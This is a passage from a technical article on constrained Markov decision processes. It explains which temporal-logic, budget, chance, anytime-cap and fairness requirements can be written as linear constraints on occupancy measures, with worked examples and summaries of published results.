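The sum on the right is the probability of settling in $C$. The constraint caps a ratio, but it is still linear because the denominator has been multiplied out. For the second pump, with settling probability $m$, it becomes $0.10m\le0.05m$, which holds only if $m=0$, so the operator must always install the first pump. Křetínský gives the same two options for a minimum frequency, which can be bounded on average over all runs or within each component.

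Even the bound within each component may not hold on every run if the agent can randomise at the start. The machine has only one maximal end component. A policy that runs it fast forever with probability 0.3, and carefully forever otherwise, spends $0.3\times16.7\%=5\%$ of the time in repair on average. It satisfies both versions of the constraint, although 30% of its runs spend 16.7% of the time there. The bound applies to individual runs only if the agent, once settled, follows a stationary policy that keeps moving through the whole component.

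### Logic, frequencies and reward in one program

Křetínský combines an LTL rule, frequency limits and an average reward in one linear program. It has variables for what happens before the agent settles and others for what happens afterwards. On the product, let $y(s,a)$ be the expected number of times the agent takes an action before settling, $z(s)$ the probability that it settles on reaching state $s$, and $x(s,a)$ the long-run frequency. The main equations are

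$$\sum_a y(s,a)+z(s)=\mu(s)+\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,y(s',a'),$$

$$\sum_a x(s,a)=\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,x(s',a'),$$

$$\sum_{s\in C}z(s)=\sum_{(s,a)\in C}x(s,a)\quad\text{for each maximal end component } C.$$

The first line tracks the agent until it settles, and the second balances long-run visits. The third links them by requiring the probability of settling in a component to equal the share of time spent there. The settling probabilities must also add up to 1. Because the third line links the first two, the program works without assuming that every policy leads to a single recurrent group of states.

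The requirements are then linear constraints on $x$. If an LTL rule must hold with probability at least $\theta$, the frequencies outside the accepting components must sum to at most $1-\theta$. Frequency limits and a minimum average reward are also bounds on weighted sums and need no extra variables. Since everything is in one program, the planner can trade a little reward in one component for a better chance of reaching another. A method that first optimised each component separately would miss such trades.

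The program can, however, accept combinations that no agent with finite memory can achieve. Křetínský's example has two states, which we can think of as a field and a base. In the field, the drone can stay or fly to base, and from base it returns at the next step. Suppose it must visit the base infinitely often but spend 100% of its time in the field. It can do both if, when in the field at step $n$, it flies to base with probability $1/n$. It then keeps visiting the base forever, but less and less often, with about 14 visits expected in the first million steps. Any policy with finite memory that keeps returning to base spends a positive share of its time there.

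If the owner accepts a small error in the frequency, a stationary policy with a small constant probability of flying to base is enough. But an owner who asks for visits "again and again" probably doesn't want them to become ever rarer. To prevent this, Křetínský sets a minimum frequency for the accepting states, such as one visit per 100 steps on average, which adds one more linear constraint.

### One policy, two measures

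Long-run averages don't depend on how the agent performs at the start. Kalagarla and colleagues want early performance to count, so they maximise a discounted reward, while requiring an LTL rule to hold with probability 1. The reward is linear in the discounted measure. As shown above, that measure doesn't determine whether the rule holds, so the rule needs an undiscounted measure.

The first step is to turn the rule into a reaching problem by giving each accepting step of the automaton a small fixed probability of leading to a new absorbing goal state. An agent that makes infinitely many accepting steps then reaches the goal with probability 1, and for stationary policies the converse also holds. The equivalence fails for probabilities below 1, because the probability of reaching the goal can be far higher than the probability of satisfying the rule. Suppose a drone starts at base and must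 return there infinitely often, each visit to base leads to the goal with probability 0.1, and the drone is lost on 1% of its patrols. It reaches the goal with probability $0.1/(1-0.9\times0.99)\approx0.92$, but without the artificial goal it would eventually be lost with probability 1. Requiring a probability of at least 0.9 of reaching the goal would therefore allow this drone, even though it satisfies the rule with probability 0.

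Each measure has its own linear flow equations, but both must come from the same policy. If that policy is stationary, then in every state that it visits,

$$\frac{x_{\text{reward}}(s,a)}{\sum_b x_{\text{reward}}(s,b)}=\frac{x_{\text{rule}}(s,a)}{\sum_b x_{\text{rule}}(s,b)}.$$

This condition isn't linear, like the earlier rules that equate action probabilities. Costs with different discount factors cause the same difficulty. Leaving the condition out would make the program useless. Suppose the drone starts in the field, earns 1 for each step there and nothing at base, and has a discount factor of 0.9. The reward measure would describe a drone that stays in the field forever, for a total discounted reward of 10, while the rule measure would describe one that keeps flying to base. Both measures would satisfy their own equations, but no single policy would produce both.

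Kalagarla and colleagues make both measures describe the same deterministic policy by adding a binary variable $\Delta(s,a)$ for each state and action. At most one action per state may have $\Delta=1$, and both measures must be zero wherever $\Delta=0$. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, which solvers can handle at moderate sizes but which has no known polynomial-time algorithm. Further discounted rewards, each with its own discount factor and measure, can be added in the same way.

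Restricting the search to deterministic policies can lower the value achieved. The drone's only deterministic stationary policy that satisfies the rule flies to base at every opportunity, so it spends every other step there and has a value of 5.26. A policy that flies to base with probability 1% at each step in the field also satisfies the rule with probability 1, and it has a value of 9.91. Lowering the 1% towards zero raises the value towards 10 without reaching it, so there is no best randomised policy.

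### Adding a deadline

The drone's owner can avoid both problems by limiting how long the drone may stay away, for example by requiring it to be at base at least once in every 20 consecutive steps. If the state includes a counter of the steps since the last visit, the rule is that the counter must never reach 20. This is an avoidance rule, so a constraint on the discounted measure can express it exactly, and the planner needs neither a second measure nor binary variables. The best policy visits the base every twentieth step and has a value of 9.85.

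*Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo, 2021) does this systematically for tasks with a fixed number of steps. It uses part of signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL whose operators have time limits. A typical rule is "reach the charger within 60 steps and then stay there for ten steps". A counter records how many steps in a row the agent has spent at the charger and resets to zero when it leaves. A flag records whether the agent has completed the ten steps in time. The rule holds exactly when the flag is 1 at the end, so the probability of satisfying the rule is linear in the per-time-step measure. This method doesn't require finding end components, and the agent doesn't have to remember that it has settled.

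Counting up to ten steps in a row takes 11 counter values, and the flag has three values (one of them for "too early to tell"), so the program needs at most 33 copies of each original state at each time step. A rule with three counters of this size and the same flag needs up to 3,993 copies.

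## Which resource limits are linear: average use, a hard cap, or the chance of overspending?

The drone's counter measured time. A counter can also measure money, fuel or energy, but not every resource limit needs one. Let $C$ be the total an agent spends in a run and $B$ its budget. "Stay within budget" can mean three things:

- average use: $\mathbb{E}[C]\le B$;
- a hard cap: $\Pr(C\le B)=1$;
- a limit on the chance of overspending: $\Pr(C>B)\le\delta$.

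One system may need all three kinds of limit. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) describes a vehicle that must never run out of fuel, must keep its expected CO₂ emissions within a limit, and may exceed a limit on wear only with small probability.

An average-use limit bounds the expected sum of per-step resource use, so it is linear in the ordinary occupancy measure. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the dual of the linear program, which has one multiplier for each limit. In effect, the agent maximises reward minus the multiplier times use. The multiplier is the same whether the agent has used nothing so far or far more than $B$.

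### Two purchases and a budget of 4

An agent makes two purchases with a budget of 4. Each time, it can pay a fixed price of 1 or take a gamble that costs 4 with probability 1/4 and nothing otherwise. Both options cost 1 on average, so every policy spends 2 in expectation, even if its second choice depends on what the first purchase cost.

| Policy | Expected spending | Highest possible spending | Chance of spending more than 4 | Expected excess over 4 |
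|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure price twice | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gamble twice | 2 | 8 | 1/16 | 0.25 |
| One of each | 2 | 5 | 1/4 | 0.25 |

A single lost gamble uses exactly 4, so an agent that gambles twice overspends only if it loses both times. An agent that combines a gamble with a sure purchase overspends whenever it loses the gamble.

A limit on average use does bound the chance of overspending. By Markov's inequality, $\Pr(C>B)\le\mathbb{E}[C]/B$, which is 1/2 here. But guaranteeing a chance of at most 1/16 this way would require capping expected spending at 0.25, and no policy in the example has expected spending that low.

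Changing the weights on the same measure can't capture the chance of overspending. Suppose one agent flips a coin at the start and then either gambles on both purchases or pays the sure price for both. Another flips a coin to decide which purchase to gamble on and pays the sure price for the other. Each agent gambles with probability 0.5 at each purchase, so their per-time-step measures are identical. Yet the first overspends with probability 1/32 and the second with probability 1/4. A limit of 0.1 on the chance of overspending would allow the first agent and rule out the second, so it fails the same-measure test.

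A hard cap of 5 also fails the test, because the first agent may spend 8 while the second never spends more than 5. A hard cap of 4 passes only because a single policy satisfies it. The owner can ban gambles.

### Putting the remaining budget in the state

The remaining budget $b$ starts at 4. Before the second purchase it is 3 if the agent paid the sure price, 4 if it won its gamble, and 0 if it lost. Let $s$ and $g$ be the probabilities of choosing the sure price and the gamble at the first purchase. Let $s_b$ and $g_b$ be the probabilities of reaching the second purchase with $b$ left and then making each choice. The flow equations are

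$$s+g=1,\qquad s_3+g_3=s,\qquad s_4+g_4=\tfrac34 g,\qquad s_0+g_0=\tfrac14 g,$$

and the limit on overspending is

$$\tfrac14 g_3+s_0+\tfrac14 g_0\le\delta.$$

Each weight is the fixed probability that the second purchase exceeds the remaining budget, so the constraint is linear. Setting $\delta=0$ gives the hard cap, which forces $g=0$.

Suppose each gamble is worth 1 to the agent, perhaps because it buys better goods, and $\delta=0.05$. The best policy gambles at the first purchase with probability 0.8 and repeats that choice at the second. It overspends with probability $0.8/16=0.05$ and makes 1.6 gambles on average.

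In *A Convex Analytic Approach to Risk-Aware Markov Decision Processes* (2015), William Haskell and Rahul Jain enlarge the state to write chance-constrained problems as linear programs in occupancy measures. If there are infinitely many possible totals, these programs are infinite and need a finite approximation.

An agent that reads the counter may take more risk when little money is left. After losing the first gamble, the purchasing agent has nothing left, so paying the sure price would certainly exceed the budget, while gambling again would exceed it only 25% of the time. *The Odds of Staying on Budget* (Haase and Kiefer, 2014) gives an example with a budget of 5. The agent first pays 1 or 3 with equal probability, then chooses between a sure cost of 3 and an even gamble between 1 and 6. It should take the sure cost after paying 1 and gamble after paying 3. This keeps it within budget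 with probability 3/4, compared with 1/2 for a policy that makes the same choice in both cases.

Once a run is over budget, a limit on the chance of overspending does nothing to restrain further spending. An owner who also cares about the size of the excess can limit its expected value. In the example this is

$$\tfrac14 g_3+s_0+g_0\le e,$$

where $e$ is the permitted average excess. The weight on $g_0$ is now 1, because a second lost gamble exceeds the budget by 4 and happens with probability 1/4. Under this limit, gambling twice is as bad as making one purchase of each kind. In longer runs, the counter has to keep recording amounts below zero. (The variance of spending and its average over the worst runs still don't give linear limits.)

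A planner may also choose to break a limit if doing so uses few resources. Schmid and colleagues tested a delivery robot that had to reach its target safely with probability at least 0.6 while using little energy. Under the standard objective, the robot sometimes gave up on the delivery to save energy and otherwise took a long, safe route. Under their objective, which counts only the energy used in safe runs, the average energy used in successful deliveries fell from 21.8 to 19.7 in 1,000 simulations.

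### The price of the counter

With whole-number costs, a counter for a budget of $B$ needs at most $B+2$ values, one for each amount from 0 to $B$ and one for "over budget". A model with 100 states, 5 actions and 50 time steps has 25,000 variables. Tracking a $10,000 budget in whole dollars raises this to about 250 million. If every price is a multiple of $100, counting in hundreds of dollars reduces it to 2.55 million.

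Counter sizes multiply, as with other added memory. For the vehicle, a fuel counter with 51 permitted values and a wear counter with 102 would create up to 5,202 copies of every original state. The limit on expected CO₂ needs no counter, so it adds no copies.

Haase and Kiefer study whether any policy can keep the total within $B$ with probability at least $\tau$. Solving a linear program on the enlarged state settles this question in time polynomial in $B$. But a budget of 1,000,000 takes seven digits to write down, and the counter has about a million values. The program can therefore be exponentially larger than the description of the problem.

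They show that this difficulty doesn't come only from the choice of method. If a run can never return to a state it has left, the question is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Most researchers expect PSPACE-complete problems to have no polynomial-time algorithm. If runs can contain cycles and the owner may combine several inequalities, as in "spend exactly $T$", the question is EXP-complete, so it provably has no polynomial-time algorithm.

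Haase and Kiefer leave open whether the question is as hard as that for a plain cap in a model with cycles. *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues, 2018) settles a closely related question. If every step costs 1 and the agent wants to reach a target within $n$ steps, deciding whether a given first action is optimal is EXP-complete when $n$ is written in ordinary digits. Planning under a plain cap can therefore be just as hard, although this result concerns the best action rather than whether some policy reaches a given probability.

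An agent with a plain cap may need the counter, because using less of the resource isn't always better. In the problem constructed for the PSPACE proof, each unit used brings a small chance that the run ends at once in success, while reaching the last state uses $B+1$ units. The agent therefore does best to use as much as it can without exceeding $B$. It chooses some of the amounts and the others are random, so its best choice depends on exactly how much it has already used.

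An owner may also want to know the smallest budget that is enough with probability $\tau$. Haase and Kiefer find it by binary search, which takes at most 20 linear programs for budgets up to a million. In the purchase example, the smallest budget that can be enough with probability 0.9 is 2. For probability 0.5 it is 0, because two gambles cost nothing with probability 9/16.

### Caps that apply at every moment

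Total resource use can be within the limit at the end of a run even if the resource ran out along the way. For example, a car with a 50-litre tank can't burn 60 litres and then refuel, even though its net use at the end would be within the limit if refuelling counts as negative use. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study caps that must hold with certainty after every step.

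Their planner works forward from the start. For each pair of state and amount spent that it reaches, it keeps only the actions that cannot push total spending over the cap, then adds the pairs those actions can lead to. The result is an unconstrained MDP. If a pair has no permitted action, the planner treats it as a dead end to avoid.

McMahan and Zhu prove that for any randomised policy that satisfies the cap, some deterministic policy also satisfies it and has at least as high a value. This agrees with the geometry of "never go there" rules, since the cap forbids every state in which the agent is over budget. But the deterministic policy's choices have to depend on the amount spent. With a cap of 5 and gambles worth 1 each, the purchasing agent should gamble first, gamble again if it won, and otherwise pay the sure price. It makes 1.75 gambles on average, compared with 1 for the best policy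 that ignores the outcome of the first purchase. McMahan and Zhu show that the loss from ignoring the amount spent can be arbitrarily large, even with one state, two actions and two steps.

The best value can also jump when the cap changes slightly. With a cap of 4.99, the purchasing agent can't gamble, because a lost gamble and a sure purchase together cost 5. Raising the cap to 5 raises the average number of gambles from 0 to 1.75.

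Finding the best policy is NP-hard even with a single state and no randomness. The proof uses the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits under a weight limit. At each step the agent is offered one item, whose value is the reward and whose weight is the cost.

With two caps, even finding a policy that satisfies both is NP-hard. Suppose the first cap limits the total weight of the chosen items to at most $T$. The second cap applies to an account that starts at zero, gains the weight of every item taken, loses $T$ at the last step, and must never be negative. The agent can satisfy both caps only if the weights of the chosen items add up to exactly $T$, and deciding whether that is possible is another classic NP-hard problem.

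The number of possible running cost totals can double at every step. In McMahan and Zhu's tests with random costs, the exact method took about a minute to solve problems of 15 steps. Their approximation for a run of $H$ steps rounds each cost down to a multiple of $\varepsilon/H$. This understates the total by at most $\varepsilon$, so the planner finds a policy at least as valuable as the best one under the true cap, but that policy may exceed the cap by up to $\varepsilon$. The approximation takes polynomial time if the number of caps is fixed and no single cost is extremely large. With a permitted excess of 10%, it solved problems of 100 steps in about two seconds.

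If the agent must never exceed the cap, the planner can run the same method with a cap of $B-\varepsilon$. The method then guarantees only the best value under the smaller cap, which may be much lower than the best value under $B$. For the purchasing agent with a cap of 5, a margin of 0.01 would rule out every gamble. But in McMahan and Zhu's random problems, with horizons of 10 to 50 steps, the values of the strict and relaxed versions stayed close even in the worst trials.

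*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) avoids this choice for a single cap by rounding rewards instead of costs. The state stores how much reward the agent still has to deliver, and the planner minimises spending. Rounding then slightly lowers the policy's value but leaves the cap intact. The method also finds deterministic policies under one average-use limit, but it can't handle a limit on the chance of overspending. For such limits, even approximating the best deterministic policy is NP-hard if the policy must satisfy the limit exactly. McMahan's 2025 paper gives the first polynomial-time approximation for chance limits by allowing a small violation of the constraint.

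### Rounding on the safe side

*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) requires the discounted total cost to stay within a budget $d$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, where each step costs between 0 and 1. In an infinite run, this total can take infinitely many values, so an exact counter may need infinitely many too. The paper uses a finite counter whose rounding never makes an over-budget run count as within budget.

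The designer chooses an allowance $\alpha$ for distant costs and a unit $\eta$ for the counter. The counter runs for $H$ steps, long enough that all later costs add up to at most $\alpha$. Its starting value and the charge at step $h$ are

$$b_0=\left\lfloor\frac{d-\alpha}{\eta}\right\rfloor,\qquad w_h(s,a)=\left\lceil\frac{\gamma^h c(s,a)}{\eta}\right\rceil.$$

The brackets round the starting budget down and every charge up. If the counter never falls below zero, the true costs of the first $H$ steps add up to at most $d-\alpha$. Later costs add at most $\alpha$, so the total for the whole run is at most $d$. The true chance of overspending is therefore at most the chance that the counter falls below zero.

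With a discount factor of 0.9, $d=3$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the counter has to run for 47 steps. If the unit is 0.05, the counter starts at 58, and a cost of 0.33 at the first step uses 7 units, or 0.35. Rounding can add almost 0.05 at each step, or almost 2.35 in total, so the counter might reject a run whose true total is only slightly above 0.6. A unit of 0.001 reduces the total rounding error to less than 0.05, but the counter then has 2,902 values instead of 60.

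When the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities, it has to estimate them from samples. For every state and action, Lu and Yi draw the same number of next states from a simulator and form a set of transition probabilities consistent with the data. They then work backwards from step $H$, using the probabilities in each set that make overspending most likely. Each state and action needs only one set for all time steps and counter values, because the remaining budget doesn't affect the transition probabilities. A finer counter therefore takes more computation but hardly any more data.

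Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the number of samples they need for each state and action is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{1}{\big((1-\gamma)\varepsilon\big)^2}+\frac{1}{\rho^2}\right).$$

With high probability, the chosen policy satisfies the original limit and its value is within $\varepsilon$ of a benchmark, apart from any error by the planner. The benchmark is the best policy whose chance of overspending, as measured by the rounded counter, is at least $\rho$ below the limit. The total number of samples grows in proportion to the number of states, whereas an earlier bound grew with the square of that number. Lu and Yi also prove a matching lower bound, so no method can succeed with substantially fewer samples in the worst case.

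The $\rho$ term, which accounts for checking safety, is the larger term only if $\rho<(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$. With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the margin $\rho$ would have to be below half a percentage point.

These results assume that each action has only a few possible next states and that a planner can find the best deterministic policy in the rounded model. Lu and Yi show that finding the best deterministic policy under a discounted chance limit is NP-hard. If the transition probabilities are known and the agent may randomise, a linear program over states, time steps and counter values is enough.

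One test of the method used a battery in a simulated 14-bus power grid, with a 15% limit on the chance that discounted line overloads would exceed 0.3. A comparison method instead capped the expected overload at $0.15\times0.3=0.045$, which guarantees the 15% limit by Markov's inequality. With 5,000 samples per state and action, the chance-based method found the best deterministic policy in all 60 trials, with a return of 4.464. The comparison method found no acceptable policy with 10,000 samples or fewer, and even with known transitions its best return was 4.455. The returns differ by only about 0.2%, so the main advantage of the chance-based method in this test was that it needed less data.

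### Why the same limit is often called non-convex

Lu and Yi write that chance limits break the occupancy-measure structure and generally lead to a non-convex feasible set. Yi (2026) writes that the set of acceptable policies is also generally non-convex. Both claims are consistent with the linear constraint on the enlarged state, which describes a different set.

Suppose the purchasing agent may overspend with probability at most 1/16. Always paying the sure price is acceptable, and so is always gambling. The policy halfway between them gambles independently with probability 0.5 at each purchase. It overspends with probability 9/64, or about 14%, which exceeds the limit. The set of acceptable policies is therefore non-convex when policies are represented as lists of action probabilities.

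Adding the counter to the state does not change this. If the agent ignores the counter and flips a fresh coin each time, it still overspends 14% of the time. The set becomes convex only when we represent each policy by its occupancy measure on the enlarged state. The midpoint of the two original measures is then the measure of an agent that flips one coin and makes the same choice twice, which overspends with probability 1/32. The policy recovered from this midpoint has the same measure without storing the coin flip. It takes the sure option if 3 is left and gambles if 4 or 0 is left.

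The distinction matters for learning methods that adjust action probabilities directly, as most methods that train neural networks do. Lu and Yi's second algorithm is one of these methods. Its policy takes the rounded budget as an input, but the algorithm is only guaranteed to end near a point where small changes to the policy no longer improve it, which may be far from the best policy. The algorithm then tests the policy on fresh runs and returns "unresolved" if the policy fails. With one limit, a margin of one percentage point and 95% confidence, the test takes about 74,000 runs.

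## Which fairness requirements are linear?

A budget limits how much an agent uses in total. Fairness rules concern how an agent divides something, such as loans, vaccines or bus services, among people or groups. Let $u_i(s,a)$ be the benefit to person $i$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The person's expected benefit over a run is

$$U_i=\sum_{s,a}u_i(s,a)\,x(s,a),$$

which is linear in the occupancy measure. Whether a fairness rule is linear therefore depends on how it combines the numbers $U_1,\dots,U_n$.

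### Floors and gaps

A floor, $U_i\ge b$, is one linear constraint per person. A cap on the gap between two groups, $|U_1-U_2|\le\varepsilon$, is two constraints, one for each sign. Ten groups have 45 pairs, so capping every gap separately takes 90 constraints. A designer can instead add two variables, $\ell$ and $h$, and require $\ell\le U_i\le h$ for each group and $h-\ell\le\varepsilon$, which takes only 21 constraints.

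Several recent definitions of long-term group fairness constrain gaps of this kind. *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) caps the difference between groups' expected returns. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) bounds the difference between groups' mean scores. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) requires groups' qualifications to improve equally on average. The improvement over a run is the sum of the improvements at each step, so this requirement also constrains a gap between expected sums.

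In the multi-task paper, groups may start in different states and have different transition probabilities, so each group has its own occupancy measure. The cap is jointly linear in these measures if the agent may use a different policy for each group. If the agent must use the same policy for every group, the measures must satisfy the same non-linear condition as the drone's two measures.

A cap on the gap between people's costs can make everyone worse off. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares an outcome in which two people have costs of 1 and 2 with one in which both have a cost of 3. The second outcome is better by the Gini index, a common measure of inequality, and it is the only one of the two that a cap of 0.5 on the gap would allow. Adding a limit of 2 on each person's cost would rule out the second outcome as well, which would show the planner that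 the two requirements conflict.

Fairness floors can also reduce total reward. In an example from *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (2025), an agent moves around a graph whose nodes belong to different groups. Without a fairness rule, its best policy is to stay at a node of one group forever, for an average reward of at most 0.3. A floor of 0.04 on every group's average reward makes it spread its visits more evenly. As the floor rises, total reward falls until all groups get the same reward.

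### Giving more weight to the worst-off

The generalized Gini welfare function sorts benefits from lowest to highest and takes a weighted sum, with the largest weight on the lowest benefit. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, benefits of 3 and 9 have a welfare of $\tfrac23\cdot3+\tfrac13\cdot9=5$. Equal weights give the average benefit, and putting all the weight on the lowest benefit gives the max-min rule.

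A floor on this welfare can be written as a set of linear constraints, even though sorting isn't a linear operation. Because the weights decrease, the sorted order gives the smallest weighted sum. Reversing the order in the example gives $\tfrac23\cdot9+\tfrac13\cdot3=7$, compared with 5 for the sorted order. Welfare is therefore at least $b$ exactly when the weighted sum is at least $b$ for every order, and each order gives one linear constraint.

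If the weights favoured the best-off instead, the argument would fail. With a weight of 1/3 on the lower benefit and 2/3 on the higher, the divisions (3, 9) and (9, 3) both score 7. Their even mixture gives each person 6 and scores 6, so a requirement to score at least 7 fails the mixture test.

With $n$ people there are $n!$ orders, and the linear program in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) has one constraint for each. Ten people would need 3,628,800. Tu, Adulyasak and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, need only $n^2$, or 100. They add a variable $\lambda_i$ for each weight and $\nu_j$ for each person, with

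$$\lambda_i+\nu_j\le w_i\,U_j\quad\text{for all } i,j.$$

Any order pairs each weight with one person. Adding up the constraints for those pairs shows that $\sum_i\lambda_i+\sum_j\nu_j$ is at most the weighted sum for that order. This holds for every order, so the total can't exceed the welfare. By linear programming duality, the largest total the constraints allow equals the welfare. In the example, $\lambda=(1,0)$ and $\nu=(1,3)$ satisfy all four constraints and add up to 5. Requiring welfare to be at least $b$ therefore adds one more linear constraint, $\sum_i\lambda_i+\sum_j\nu_j\ge b$.

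The fairness constraints are often a small part of the program. Tu and colleagues study separate processes, such as machines awaiting replacement, that share a limited resource. Ten three-state machines have 59,049 joint states.

A floor on Nash welfare, the sum of the logarithms of the benefits, is convex but not linear. The logarithm is concave, so the requirement always passes the mixture test. For two people, a floor of $\log 16$ means $U_1U_2\ge16$. The divisions (2, 8) and (8, 2) both meet it exactly, and their even mixture, (5, 5), has a product of 25. But if the two benefits can vary independently, the boundary is a curve, so the requirement fails the flat-face test, as the limit on distance from a reference policy did. The tangent at (4, 4) gives the linear constraint $U_1+U_2\ge8$, which allows (1, 7), with a product of only 7.

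A designer may still prefer Nash welfare when people's benefits are hard to compare. If one person's benefit is recorded in cents instead of dollars, every policy's Nash welfare rises by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. With a weighted sum, the same change of units can alter the ranking.

### Loans granted per applicant

Many fairness rules concern rates. Let $G_i$ and $N_i$ be the expected numbers of loans and applicants in group $i$. The rule "approve at least 60% of applicants in group $i$" becomes $G_i-0.6N_i\ge0$, which is linear.

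Equal rates require $G_1/N_1=G_2/N_2$. If the lender's policy doesn't affect who applies, $N_1$ and $N_2$ are constants and the rule is linear. For example, with 100 applicants in the first group and 50 in the second, the rule is $G_1=2G_2$. The rule is also linear if the policy changes $N_1$ and $N_2$ but keeps their ratio fixed. Otherwise, multiplying out gives $G_1N_2=G_2N_1$, which contains products of unknowns.

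No cleverer rewriting can help, because the rule fails the mixture test. Suppose the lender can advertise broadly or target its advertising:

| Policy | Group 1, expected loans | Group 2, expected loans | Approval rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| Targeted | 9 of 10 | 0.9 of 1 | 0.90 and 0.90 |
| Even mixture | 5 of 6 | 1.45 of 2.5 | 0.83 and 0.58 |

Each advertising policy treats the groups equally, but their mixture has a gap of 25 percentage points. In the mixture, targeted advertising, which has a high approval rate, brings in five sixths of group 1's applicants but one fifth of group 2's. Any cap on the gap below 25 points therefore fails the mixture test here too.

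The same arithmetic can hide unfairness within a single run. *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) describes a bank that receives 1 blue and 100 red applicants at one step and rejects them all. At the next step it receives 100 blue applicants and 1 red one and approves them all. The groups' approval rates are equal at each step, but overall the bank approves 100 of 101 blue applicants and 1 of 101 red ones. Xu and colleagues therefore define a group's rate as its expected total loans divided by its expected total applicants, where both totals may be discounted.

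They note that a cap on the gap between such rates isn't a bound on a cumulative sum, so standard methods for constrained MDPs don't apply directly. Their method trains a policy on reward minus a penalty for the squared gap. In a lending simulation where the rates covered only applicants who would repay, this reduced the gap to 0.02, 87.5% lower than under a policy trained on reward alone.

### Fixing the common rate

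A linear program can enforce equal rates if the designer picks the common rate $\rho$ in advance. The rule then becomes two linear constraints, $G_1=\rho N_1$ and $G_2=\rho N_2$. The designer solves the program for many values of $\rho$ and keeps the best result.

Suppose the lender can also advertise broadly and approve everyone in group 2. This policy approves 1 of 2 applicants in group 1 and 4 of 4 in group 2, so it is unfair on its own, but it earns a profit of 6, compared with 4 for each of the others. Let $p$, $q$ and $r$ be the probabilities of following the broad, targeted and approve-all policies. They must add up to 1 and satisfy

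$$(1-2\rho)(p+r)+(9-10\rho)\,q=0,$$
$$(2-4\rho)\,p+(0.9-\rho)\,q+(4-4\rho)\,r=0.$$

| Common rate | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best profit | 4.00 | 4.36 | 4.63 | 4.71 | 4.00 |

Rates below 0.5 or above 0.9 are impossible. At a rate of 0.8, the lender follows the broad policy with probability 0.269, the targeted one with probability 0.375 and the approve-all one with probability 0.356. It makes 4 loans for 5 applicants in group 1 and 2.3 loans for 2.875 applicants in group 2. In a finer scan, the maximum is 4.73, near a rate of 0.78.

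A coarse scan can miss solutions. With only the broad and targeted policies, the rates can be equal only at 0.5 and 0.9, and a scan that skips those values finds nothing. The designer can avoid this by allowing a small gap between the rates, for example by requiring both to lie between $\rho$ and $\rho+0.05$ and raising $\rho$ in steps of 0.01. Any policy with a gap of at most 4 points then lies in one of the bands, so the scan finds a policy that is at least as good as the best of these and has a gap of at most 5 points.

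The size of the scan depends on how many kinds of rate must be equal, not on the number of groups, because all groups share the same value of each rate. If groups must have equal approval rates both among people who would repay and among people who would default, the designer has to scan over two rates. With steps of 0.01, that means solving 10,201 programs instead of 101.

Maximising the lower of the two rates is easier than equalising them. The constraints $G_i\ge\rho N_i$ only get stricter as $\rho$ rises, so the designer can find the highest possible $\rho$ by repeatedly halving the range, solving ten linear programs to find it to within 0.001.

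Maximising a single rate takes just one program. The Charnes–Cooper transformation, which *The Dually Flat Geometry of Planning as Inference* (2026) applies to occupancy measures, rescales the measure so that the denominator equals 1 and the rate equals the numerator. The rescaling can't remove two different denominators at once, so it doesn't solve the problem of equal rates.

### When decisions change who is qualified

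Whether a rate has a fixed denominator can depend on which fairness definition a lender adopts. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, consider three, and cap the gap between two groups at every step:

- qualification parity compares the shares of each group who would repay;
- accuracy parity compares the shares for whom the decision was correct, meaning approval for those who would repay and rejection for the rest;
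- equality of opportunity compares approval rates among those who would repay.

Group sizes are constant in the model, so the gaps in qualification and accuracy are linear in the per-time-step measure. Equality of opportunity divides by the number of people who would repay. This number is fixed at the first step, but later it depends on earlier loans, because repaying raises a person's credit score and defaulting lowers it. The constraint is then no longer linear.

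Valdrighi and colleagues also address missing outcomes, since a lender never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. If the lender calculates equality of opportunity from approved applicants alone, both groups have an approval rate of 100%, so the measured difference is always zero. Their method trains a second model to predict the missing outcomes. It also encourages approval of some doubtful applicants, which makes those predictions more reliable.

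The table shows the average gap, followed by the final resources of an agent that starts with 1,000. The target was a gap of at most 0.05.

| Simulation | Trained on reward only | Valdrighi and colleagues | Fairness method given all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending, equality of opportunity | 0.38; 1,625 | 0.03; 1,246 | 0.05; 1,157 |
| Bail, accuracy parity | 0.09; 999 | 0.05; 991 | 0.08; 920 |
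| School admission, qualification parity | 0.15; 1,220 | 0.12; 1,132 | 0.12; 1,069 |

In the lending simulation, closing the gap reduced profit by about 61%. Given only approved applicants' outcomes in this test, Xu and colleagues' method left a gap of 0.30. No method met the target for school admissions. Current decisions can't change how qualified the groups already are, so if the starting gap exceeds the cap, a constraint that applies from the first step has no solution. A designer would have to start with a looser cap and tighten it over time.

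### Fair on average or fair in each run

All the rules so far compare expected totals. If a coin flip decides which of two people gets everything, their expected benefits are equal, although every run is as unequal as possible.

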